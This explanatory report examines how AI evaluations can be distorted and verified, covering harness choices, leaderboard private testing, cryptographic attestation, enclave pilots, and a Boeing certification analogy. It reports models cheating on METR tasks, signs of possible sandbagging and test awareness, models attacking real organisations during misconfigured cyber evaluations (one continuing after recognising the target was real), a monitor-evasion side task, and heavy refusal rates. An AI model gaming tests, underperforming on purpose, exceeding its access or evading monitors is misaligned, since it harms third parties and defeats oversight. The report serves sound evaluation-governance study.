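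It is harder to say which harness is fairer. ARC Prize argues that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. OpenAI would reply that this harness removes memory its products normally have. I find OpenAI's argument stronger for comparisons with people, since human players do not forget their plans after every move.

ARC Prize's comparison with human testers comes from the Provider Adapter harness, where Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning that this harness carries from one request to the next, so it knows less about how Astra got its score.

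Giving a model tools also changes what its score measures. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code, and Astra built its own maze solvers and planners. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

ARC Prize has good rules for these choices. Its staff write a configuration for each model, and tools stay off unless the configuration enables them. Anyone with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about testing that lab's models. AI companies may donate money or computing credits, but they get no say over methods or timing. However, the Astra results do not match one rule. As of November 2026, the policy capped each run at $10,000, and all 12 runs in the table cost more.

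Developers can also change the figures after a test has ended. The Next Web, citing Fortune, says OpenAI altered five figures in its Astra launch post after publishing it. Sol's score on a hacking benchmark, for instance, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which reflected a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

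### Scoring the same runs differently

An evaluator can change a result without altering the model or the harness. For example, METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated cheating.

The range is so wide because a strong model's time horizon depends heavily on how it does on the longest tasks. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of those tasks. Counting the attempts as successes gave a figure well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

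METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense if the aim is to measure honest work, but it may underrate a model that cheated on a task it could have solved properly. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so whoever writes the instructions may influence the score before anyone decides how to treat cheating.

Because METR had a standard rule, it did not have to choose a method after seeing the result each one would produce. It also published the alternatives, so readers could see how much the result depended on the rule. The same issue had come up on a smaller scale with GPT-5.4, whose time horizon fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified some of its successes. OpenAI recommends that reports explain which successes the evaluator disqualified and why.

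OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to check for four other problems: refusals that hide an ability, tasks or answers that the model has seen before, broken tasks, and deliberate underperformance. Deliberate underperformance is especially hard to rule out from scores. In a test by Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 answered correctly even when it had a reason to do badly, but 52% of its reasoning samples showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test.

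### Llama 4 and private testing

LMArena, now called Arena, runs a public leaderboard of chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. LMArena then uses the Bradley–Terry statistical model to estimate each chatbot's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents.

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This version, submitted by Meta, was customised to appeal to human voters. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, users noticed that the public release lacked the submitted version's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the match-ups and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

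Meta had partly disclosed the customisation by including the word "Experimental" in the model's name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. But readers were not told that the score did not apply to the model they could download. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* limited the leaderboard to generally available models, but this did little to prevent confusion when a model's name could refer to more than one version.

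Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went beyond one model. They combined several sources covering 2 million match-ups, 243 models and 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected random match-ups from the site to identify models that companies were testing privately under false names. They found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google.

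A provider that tests several versions and publishes only the best score gains an advantage even if the versions are equally good. Each score is an estimate with some random error. If β̂₁ to β̂ₙ are the estimated scores of *n* versions drawn from the same distribution, then

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ]

whenever there are at least two versions and the scores vary at all. In words, the best of several scores will on average be higher than any one of them chosen in advance. Some of the gain may come from finding a better model, and some of it is luck.

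Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, to the real leaderboard. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. This is correct but does not answer the objection, because a provider that can hide the lower score benefits from the noise. In this example, publishing the better score instead of one picked at random would have raised the provider's score by 8.5 points on average.

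The size of the effect is much less certain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two inconsistent figures from its simulation, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and one of about 50 points from 20. LMArena said such figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. Both sides had a stake in the argument, since LMArena was defending its product and many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

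Private testing also gives providers examples of what visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's fine-tuning data from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training had limited benefits on other tasks, which suggests the model had mostly adapted to the test. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the experiment does not show how far a model would rise on the leaderboard itself.

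The paper's first recommendation was to publish every score permanently, including those from private tests. It also proposed a public limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time per provider, and fairer, more open rules for choosing and removing models. LMArena adopted some of this:

- By September 2025, LMArena (2025) marked the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until it had enough new votes after release. It also kept a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its methods.
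- By April 2026, under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a provider that wanted a score before release had to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one it would release. Arena would remove the model if the two differed. Providers could no longer stop the test of a public model once it had begun, but they could still choose its system prompt.
- By October 2026, the sentence about choosing a system prompt had disappeared from Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

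The written confirmation directly addresses what went wrong with Llama 4, but Arena has not adopted the main recommendation. Providers may still privately test as many versions as Arena's system can handle, see the results and withdraw any version they like.

### Misconfigured tests in 2026

Mistakes in the set-up can also harm people outside the test. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had acted against real organisations during hacking evaluations. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration, and Evidence* (2026) attributes these incidents to different causes. Misconfigured environments gave models from Anthropic and Meta access to the internet, and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI had an overly permissive list of allowed connections. OpenAI's models, which attacked Hugging Face, broke out of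 a restricted environment.

Some of the tests involved Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for several developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that the developers blamed a misconfiguration involving Irregular. Irregular replied that this was not a "sandbox escape" and that it had no open issues.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, six of which led to unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Another company, Irregular, supplied the environment. Anthropic wrote the prompt, which told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet available without either knowing. Anthropic had also deliberately run the models without its usual filters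 and monitoring, although they still had their safety training.

Irregular controlled the environment, so it was well placed to check the connections. But Anthropic told its models something it had not verified, after removing safeguards it says would have blocked their behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that both companies could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the logs as the tests ran and reviewed the records more thoroughly. It says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. That is sensible for a developer that turns off its safeguards, because it then relies on the environment to contain the model.

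The set-up only partly explains the incidents, since one of the three models continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while another stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. This is plausible, but Anthropic trained the models, so it is also the more comfortable conclusion for the company.

A different problem arose in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model was deliberately given internet access and that its cyber safeguards were deliberately turned off. Nobody had misunderstood either setting, and each may have been reasonable on its own, since real attackers use the internet and safeguards can hide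 what a model can do. Together, however, the settings left little to stop the model from affecting real systems. The institute was running the test, so it was responsible for restricting and monitoring the model. Anthropic presumably shared responsibility for the decision to turn off the safeguards, since evaluators normally cannot do this themselves.

### Who may request, approve, make and log a change

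OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state the claim, describe the tasks and identify the tested system, including its reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards. It also recommends reporting the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distorted results. This is a good list of what to record, but it includes little guidance on who may change any of these things. The cases above suggest dividing that authority into four parts.

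Both the developer and the evaluator should be able to request changes. Developers know their models well, and OpenAI had a good argument that Sol could do more than ARC Prize's harness showed. Requests should be in writing and give a reason. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a developer asks for changes only when it dislikes a score.

The evaluator should decide on changes to the harness, tools, budget and scoring, because the developer has a stake in the result. The evaluator can accept a requested change without discarding the original test, as ARC Prize did when it published both sets of scores. If a change could affect people outside the test, both the developer and the evaluator should have to approve it, considering all the settings together. Either should be able to stop a run immediately without asking the other.

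Whoever controls a component will usually have to make any changes to it. The developer changes the weights and filters, the evaluator changes the harness, and a contractor changes its own network. Someone else should then check that the change worked. In Anthropic's case, this would have meant testing the network before telling the model that it had no internet access.

The party that makes a change should not keep the only record of it. The developer and the evaluator can each keep a dated log and compare them before publication. Scores from before a change should stay in the record, along with any figures the developer later revises. Arena's private tests would not meet this standard, because a provider can withdraw a version without the public ever seeing its score.

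This arrangement takes time, which is a problem for an evaluator that has the model for only a few days. It also requires an evaluator willing to refuse a request from the company that controls its access to the next model.

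## Technical checks on the system tested and on what each side can see

An evaluator normally has to take the developer's word that the checkpoint it tested is the one the public receives. The two may differ for innocent reasons, such as training that continued after the test. But Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the version with the best safety results may not be the best product, which gives a developer a reason to swap one for the other. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and let the emission controls underperform at other times. An AI developer would not need software to detect tests, since it usually knows about every test and controls the system throughout.

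### Hashes, logs and attestation

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same one. The developer can hash the weights before the evaluation and hand over the fingerprint without revealing anything useful about the model. After the launch, someone hashes the released weights and compares the two fingerprints.

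Matching hashes prove that two files are identical, but not that either file was used to answer the evaluator's questions. An evaluator with only API access sees neither file, so a dishonest developer could hash one checkpoint and serve another. The hash also covers only the files that went into it, so the system prompt, filters and tools need separate hashes. A mismatch may be harmless, since storing the same weights at lower precision changes the hash. Still, giving a false hash is riskier for a developer than giving a vague assurance, because an auditor or court that later gains access to the servers can check the hash.

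A signed log applies the same idea to a series of events. Each entry might record the time, the model's hash, the settings and the outcome of one run, or describe one change to the set-up. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous one. Whoever writes the entry adds a digital signature, which other people can check but cannot forge without the writer's secret key. If someone later edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. A developer that held the only copy and all the keys could still rewrite the whole log, so the evaluator needs its own copy, or at least the latest hash.

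A signed log can prove that nobody has altered the entries since the writer signed them, but not that the entries were true or that the writer recorded every run. Meta tested 27 private versions on LMArena before releasing Llama 4, and even a perfect log of one version would not have shown the other 26.

Hardware attestation helps to close the gap between a file and the machine that is answering. It relies on a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how an evaluator can check one:

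1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate vouching for the matching public key.
2. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control.
3. The chip signs a report containing those hashes and a fresh random number from the evaluator, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.
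4. The evaluator compares the hashes with the values it expects. If the source code is public and always builds into exactly the same file, anyone can work out those values independently.
5. If everything matches, the evaluator sends its questions over an encrypted connection that only this enclave can read.

If the program also hashes the weights as it loads them, the signed report can link a test result to a particular model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes listing such results in a public registry and describes a prototype that ran typical benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1. Users could confirm that the released model is the tested one by comparing its hash with the registry, but only if the public product also ran in an enclave.

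Attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded particular software. The evaluator still has to trust the manufacturer, whose lowest layers of code are closed, and assume that the manufacturer will not collude with the company running the machine. A flaw in any layer of the software can also undo the protection. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves in several ways, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as how long a computation takes.

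### Comparing outputs when the weights are closed

Without attestation, an evaluator can still compare the answers that two systems give. An early method came from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The evaluator sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of a model and to the API in question. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so looking for identical text would not work. The test instead checks whether answers from the two sources resemble each other as closely as answers from the same source do. Its statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

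MMD = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two answers to the same prompt from the trusted copy, q and q′ are two answers from the API, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If the two models are the same, the MMD is zero. An estimate from samples is rarely exactly zero, so the evaluator can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the original ones.

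In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, the test detected a typical alteration, such as a watermark or weights stored at lower precision, about three times in four (median power of 77.4% at the 5% significance level). It was much weaker at detecting weights rounded to 16 bits, a very mild form of compression.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each of which was one company's service for one model. Nine companies ran them, all serving versions of Llama in summer 2024, and the reference was Meta's published weights. At the stricter 1% level, 11 of the 31 differed from the reference. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A difference does not prove dishonesty, since a company may have compressed the model to save money or set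 it up badly. Gao and colleagues declare a conflict of interest, since Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its endpoints passed. They say that they shared nothing with any of the companies before publication.

Llama's weights are public, so the testers had a trusted copy. An evaluator of a closed model has no such copy, which is also a problem for many newer methods. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the rank-based uniformity test, for example, needs a reference model on the evaluator's own computer. Some auditing methods compared in *KBF* (2026) use the developer's official API as the reference, which helps catch a dishonest reseller but not a dishonest developer.

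The evaluator can get round this by making its own reference. It saves a few hundred answers during the official test and sends the same prompts again after release, preferably from an ordinary customer account so that the developer cannot tell who is asking. The settings and filters have to be the same both times. If the first answers came from a special test version without safeguards, differences are expected and prove very little.

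Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made repeated checks far cheaper. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so they take ten readings on each occasion and average them. Their statistic is

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

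where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of token i on the two occasions and n is the number of tokens. Shuffling the readings again shows whether the difference could be chance.

They tested this method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. The table compares it with two other methods. The AUC measures how well a method separates altered models from unaltered ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

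| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

The older test did badly here partly because many of the alterations were tiny, some as small as a single step of fine-tuning. The ranking may not hold for frontier models, because Chauvin and colleagues designed both the winning method and the benchmark, and the largest model had only 8 billion parameters.

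They also monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes across 29 endpoints. The method cannot identify the cause of a change, which could be new hardware or a new model. It also needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the OpenRouter gateway returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text of the answers. It searches for prompts whose answers shift sharply after even a tiny change to the model, then monitors the answers to those prompts. It reportedly costs a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

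### How many samples a comparison needs

These tests can show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become more dangerous. To find that out, an evaluator has to count failures, which takes more samples. Suppose the tested version gave harmful answers 2% of the time and the evaluator wants to know whether the rate in the released version has risen to 5%. A standard formula gives the number of samples it needs from each version:

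n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The failure rates p₁ and p₂ are 0.02 and 0.05. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. The calculation is therefore

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0196 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 585

With 585 samples from each version, the evaluator would still miss a real difference of this size one time in five. Rarer failures need far more samples, even if one version still fails two and a half times as often as the other:

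| Failure rates | Samples from each version | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 5% | about 585 | 12 and 29 |
| 0.2% and 0.5% | about 6,080 | 12 and 30 |
| 0.02% and 0.05% | about 61,000 | 12 and 31 |

This is because the evaluator needs to see roughly a dozen failures from one version and thirty from the other, however long that takes, as the right-hand column shows. Dividing both rates by ten divides the formula's numerator by about ten and its denominator by a hundred, so n grows about tenfold.

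Running 585 samples is cheap for short questions but can be too expensive for long tasks. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the median run cost $168, so 585 runs at that price would cost about $98,000 for each version.

### Hiding the model and the questions

Both the developer and the evaluator have secrets to protect. The developer wants to protect the weights and the details of how it built the model. The evaluator wants to keep its questions out of the training data and hide its scoring methods from the developer, which could tune the model to them. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues say a mutual privacy problem arises when each side needs something the other wants to hide.

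Some developers offer not to keep test questions sent through their API, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined. Partly because of the risk of leaks, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and did not send its fully private set through the API.

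There is a reasonable case for letting the developer see the test. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but propose giving evaluators more access and information instead, even if evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

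A neutral intermediary who can see everything can protect both sides, if they can agree on one. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. Such proofs have been far too slow for large models. Gao and colleagues mention a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model.

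An evaluator can also work on a machine at the developer's site. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called this the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time. Working on site protects the model's weights well because they never leave the building. The evaluator's questions are much less protected, since the developer owns the machine and may be able to read whatever the evaluator types. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine outside scrutiny needs technical infrastructure that can scale, which is difficult if each evaluation depends on a secure room.

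### Enclave pilots

In principle, a developer can load a model's weights into a secure enclave and an evaluator can load its questions, and both stay secret because neither side can look inside. The nonprofit OpenMined, which makes open-source software for this purpose, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest proposing, reviewing and approving the code. Anthropic and the institute also received a shared log of recorded actions that they could check.

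The 2024 pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret to protect. The evaluator could also see the model's architecture. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot did not achieve its central aim of protecting two organisations' confidential material.

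A pilot announced in August 2026 came closer. AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these questions before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers in its test.

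In the procedure Trask and colleagues propose, one party launches the enclave and pays for it. The only special power this gives that party is the ability to switch the enclave off. Both parties check the attestation, upload their material and review each other's code, and nothing runs until both approve. Either party may redact parts of its code that contain trade secrets. A software tool then checks that the redacted parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

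Google could not fully meet that last condition. Gemini relies on proprietary functions, and rewriting them was too big a job for the pilot, so some code went into the enclave without being inspected or checked against the list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash, because the build requires private signing keys.

The bigger weakness is that Google was both the cloud provider and the developer of the model, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical report, many of whose authors also work at Google, supports the more modest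 claim that Google would have had to subvert its own security system to see them. This is still much better protection than a promise not to keep logs, and using a different cloud provider would strengthen it.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead of enclaves below 5%, though that figure comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA rather than from a measurement in the pilot. They consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

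Model size is a harder limit. The 2024 pilot ran on one NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such chips for the weights alone, and the connections between machines would also have to be encrypted. The pilot team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a large cluster could leak information about the model. Enclaves also suit simple questions better than tests of agents, because their privacy depends on blocking outgoing messages, which an agent using the live internet has to send.

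American government bodies are at an earlier stage. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement between OpenMined and CAISI, now AISI's American counterpart. NIST, the US standards agency, is also launching a closed testbed where developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data. Its first three tasks involve image analysis, so it will not yet help with evaluations of frontier language models.

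### Errors that pass every check

Comparing hashes would have shown that the Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena's leaderboard was not the one people could download. Technical checks would have missed other problems from 2026. When AISI's misconfigured router gave GPT-6.2 Astra a better starting position than intended, an attestation report would have confirmed only that the network was running the software AISI had loaded, including the misconfiguration. A signed log of METR's runs with GPT-5.6 Sol would not have settled how to count the cheating attempts. Hashes and signatures will also be valid if an evaluator tests a model only on the kind of hacking it is worst at.

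Hidden questions make such errors harder to catch, since outsiders cannot tell a weak set of questions from a good one. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that an accreditation body could assess the evaluators, and that tests on less sensitive subjects could be more open. Someone without a stake in the result can also review the questions in confidence, much as the National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design of AISI's simulated network.

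## What happens when the developer supplies the people

Technical checks can confirm which model answered a question, but people still choose the questions, set up the runs and decide what a strange result means. Those people often work for the developer, used to work for it, or might want to work for it in the future. These ties can distort a result even if everyone is honest.

### How honest staff can bias a test

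When a developer's own team runs the tests, the biggest risk is weak elicitation. An engineer who gets a low score on a dangerous task has to decide whether to spend another week improving the prompts, when the low score favors the launch and there is always other work to do. An engineer who gets a low score on a coding benchmark has the opposite incentive and will probably keep trying. Both can truthfully report the best score they achieved, but the measured gap between the model's useful and dangerous abilities will partly reflect how hard each engineer tried. The team also chooses the settings, and it can defend a small token budget or a plain harness as realistic. Staff who own shares lose money if a launch goes badly, and the manager who wants to launch may also decide their promotions.

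Sometimes an outside evaluator designs the test but the developer's engineers operate the system, perhaps because the model is too sensitive to share. The evaluator then relies on those engineers to explain odd results. Suppose random variation gives a model a 20% chance of crossing a danger threshold in any one evaluation. Suppose also that the engineers look for faults only when the model crosses it, find a plausible one each time, and run the evaluation again. If the second result replaces the first, the chance of reporting a crossing falls from 20% to 4% (0.2 × 0.2), even if every explanation was sincere. The evaluator can prevent this by checking reassuring results just as carefully, or by publishing both runs.

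Former employees bring knowledge that outsiders lack, and the field is small enough that evaluators depend on them. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI, and Miles Brundage left OpenAI before founding AVERI. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has one author who had worked on evaluations at OpenAI and others from Apollo Research and AISI. This doesn't show that any of these people favour a former employer, and someone who left after a dispute may well be harsher than a stranger.

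The prospect of a future job is a more predictable source of bias, because an evaluator who hopes to be hired has a reason to seem reasonable and easy to work with. Cooling-off terms, which OpenAI has adopted for its embedded evaluators, can delay such a hire, but they do little about friendships and habits of thought from an earlier job.

A developer could also have the testing done by a rival's staff, who gain nothing from favorable results, or by its own AI models, which have no shares or careers to protect. Developers have tried both, with mixed results.

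### Boeing's authorized representatives

Defenders of internal testing reply that insiders find more problems because they know the system. AI offers some support for this. OpenAI's staff, for example, worked out why ARC Prize's harness was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. But aviation offers a longer and much better documented test of the claim.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft before a manufacturer can sell it in the United States. For more than 50 years, it has let manufacturers' employees do part of this work because they know the product. Aviation authorities in other countries do the same. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how the arrangement failed. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

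Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act on its behalf, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005, the FAA established a programme that let large manufacturers appoint and manage these people themselves. Boeing had about 1,500 of them, called authorized representatives. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 staff, about two dozen of them engineers. Boeing's managers and advisers also stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, which saved the agency time but made it harder for concerns to reach the specialists.

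The FAA meant to delegate low-risk, well-understood work and keep the rest. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before certification, Boeing had 79 of 91 tasks. These included safety documents on MCAS that the FAA had originally kept. MCAS was new software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions and could activate on a reading from a single sensor.

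Boeing's insiders did find more than the regulator, including the faults that mattered most:

- In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, a representative questioned whether MCAS could activate repeatedly. Boeing made minor adjustments and concluded that the design did not violate any requirement.
- A representative also asked what would happen if MCAS received faulty sensor data. Colleagues largely dismissed the question.
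- A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the outcome catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Several representatives knew about this test.

The House committee identifies repeated activation and faulty sensor data as core factors in both crashes. None of these three concerns reached the FAA, partly because no rule required the representatives to pass them on. A technical review commissioned by the FAA concluded that the agency's own engineers would probably have recognised the danger if they had known the details of MCAS.

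The defenders are therefore right that insiders find more, but a regulator or the public benefits only if the insiders report what they find. Boeing's representatives had good reasons not to. In one case, a representative went along with a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training.

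Boeing had evidence of the pressure at the time. In November 2016 it surveyed the members of its certification unit, and more than 520 took part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% said they had experienced what they saw as undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. They mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their dual role. The survey also found that 29% worried about what would happen if they reported such pressure. Only about a third of the representatives took part, so the true figures could be higher or lower. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, stressed to Congress that 97% understood the process for reporting pressure, but this is little reassurance if many of them were afraid to use it.

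A settlement with the FAA that took effect in January 2016 barred the two most senior people in Boeing's certification unit from advocating for the company, but this had not solved the problem by the time of the survey ten months later. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the FAA later sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020, about possible undue pressure on members of the unit.

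The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The report also finds fault beyond delegation, describing two cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, one of them on the 737 MAX. Replacing Boeing's staff with public officials would not have been enough if those officials' managers gave way to the company.

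Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA now has to approve the people a manufacturer selects for its unit, and those people may contact the agency directly. The law bans supervisors from interfering with their work. It also stops the FAA from delegating decisions about critical design features until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the Act reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and furlough rankings.

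The comparison with AI is imperfect. Boeing's representatives exercised a regulator's legal powers, and the FAA could remove them, although it rarely did. An AI developer's testers normally act only for their employer, so they provide less official assurance and have less protection. Aviation also has detailed safety standards, whereas AI evaluators often disagree about what score would be dangerous. That disagreement leaves more room for judgment, and therefore for bias. But an outsider with access to a model can repeat many AI tests cheaply, while very few people can repeat a test flight. Delegating AI tests is therefore safer than delegating aircraft certification if outsiders get that access, and probably riskier if they don't.

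### Rivals testing each other

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for behaviour such as helping with misuse, flattering users and deceiving them. They published their results on the same day in August. Each company ran its tests through an API, and each relaxed some of its external filters for the other.

Both reports found strengths as well as weaknesses in the competitor's models, so neither looks like an attack. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were aligned as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall. They were more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often cooperated with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were slightly better than o3 at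 obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. On questions designed to tempt models into making things up, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, which avoided errors but made them less useful.

The two companies had more trouble with unfamiliarity than with hostility. Both mostly used tools built for their own models, and the resulting distortions went in different directions:

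| Feature of the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Anthropic ran most tests in a text-only harness optimised for Claude | OpenAI's models struggled with tools, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts |
| Anthropic could not preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns | o3 and o4-mini may have looked less capable than they were |
| Anthropic built some scenarios around Claude's known faults | Claude may have looked worse than models with different faults |
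| OpenAI reused attacks that its testers had developed against OpenAI's models | Claude may have looked better at resisting attacks |
| OpenAI's automated grader misread some indirect refusals | Claude looked easier to jailbreak than it was |

A handicap can make a model look safer. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model had to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, which made Claude look more dangerous. But Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to OpenAI's models running without reasoning, which made them less capable at everything in the test. Anthropic did not intend the set-up to make its own models look worse.

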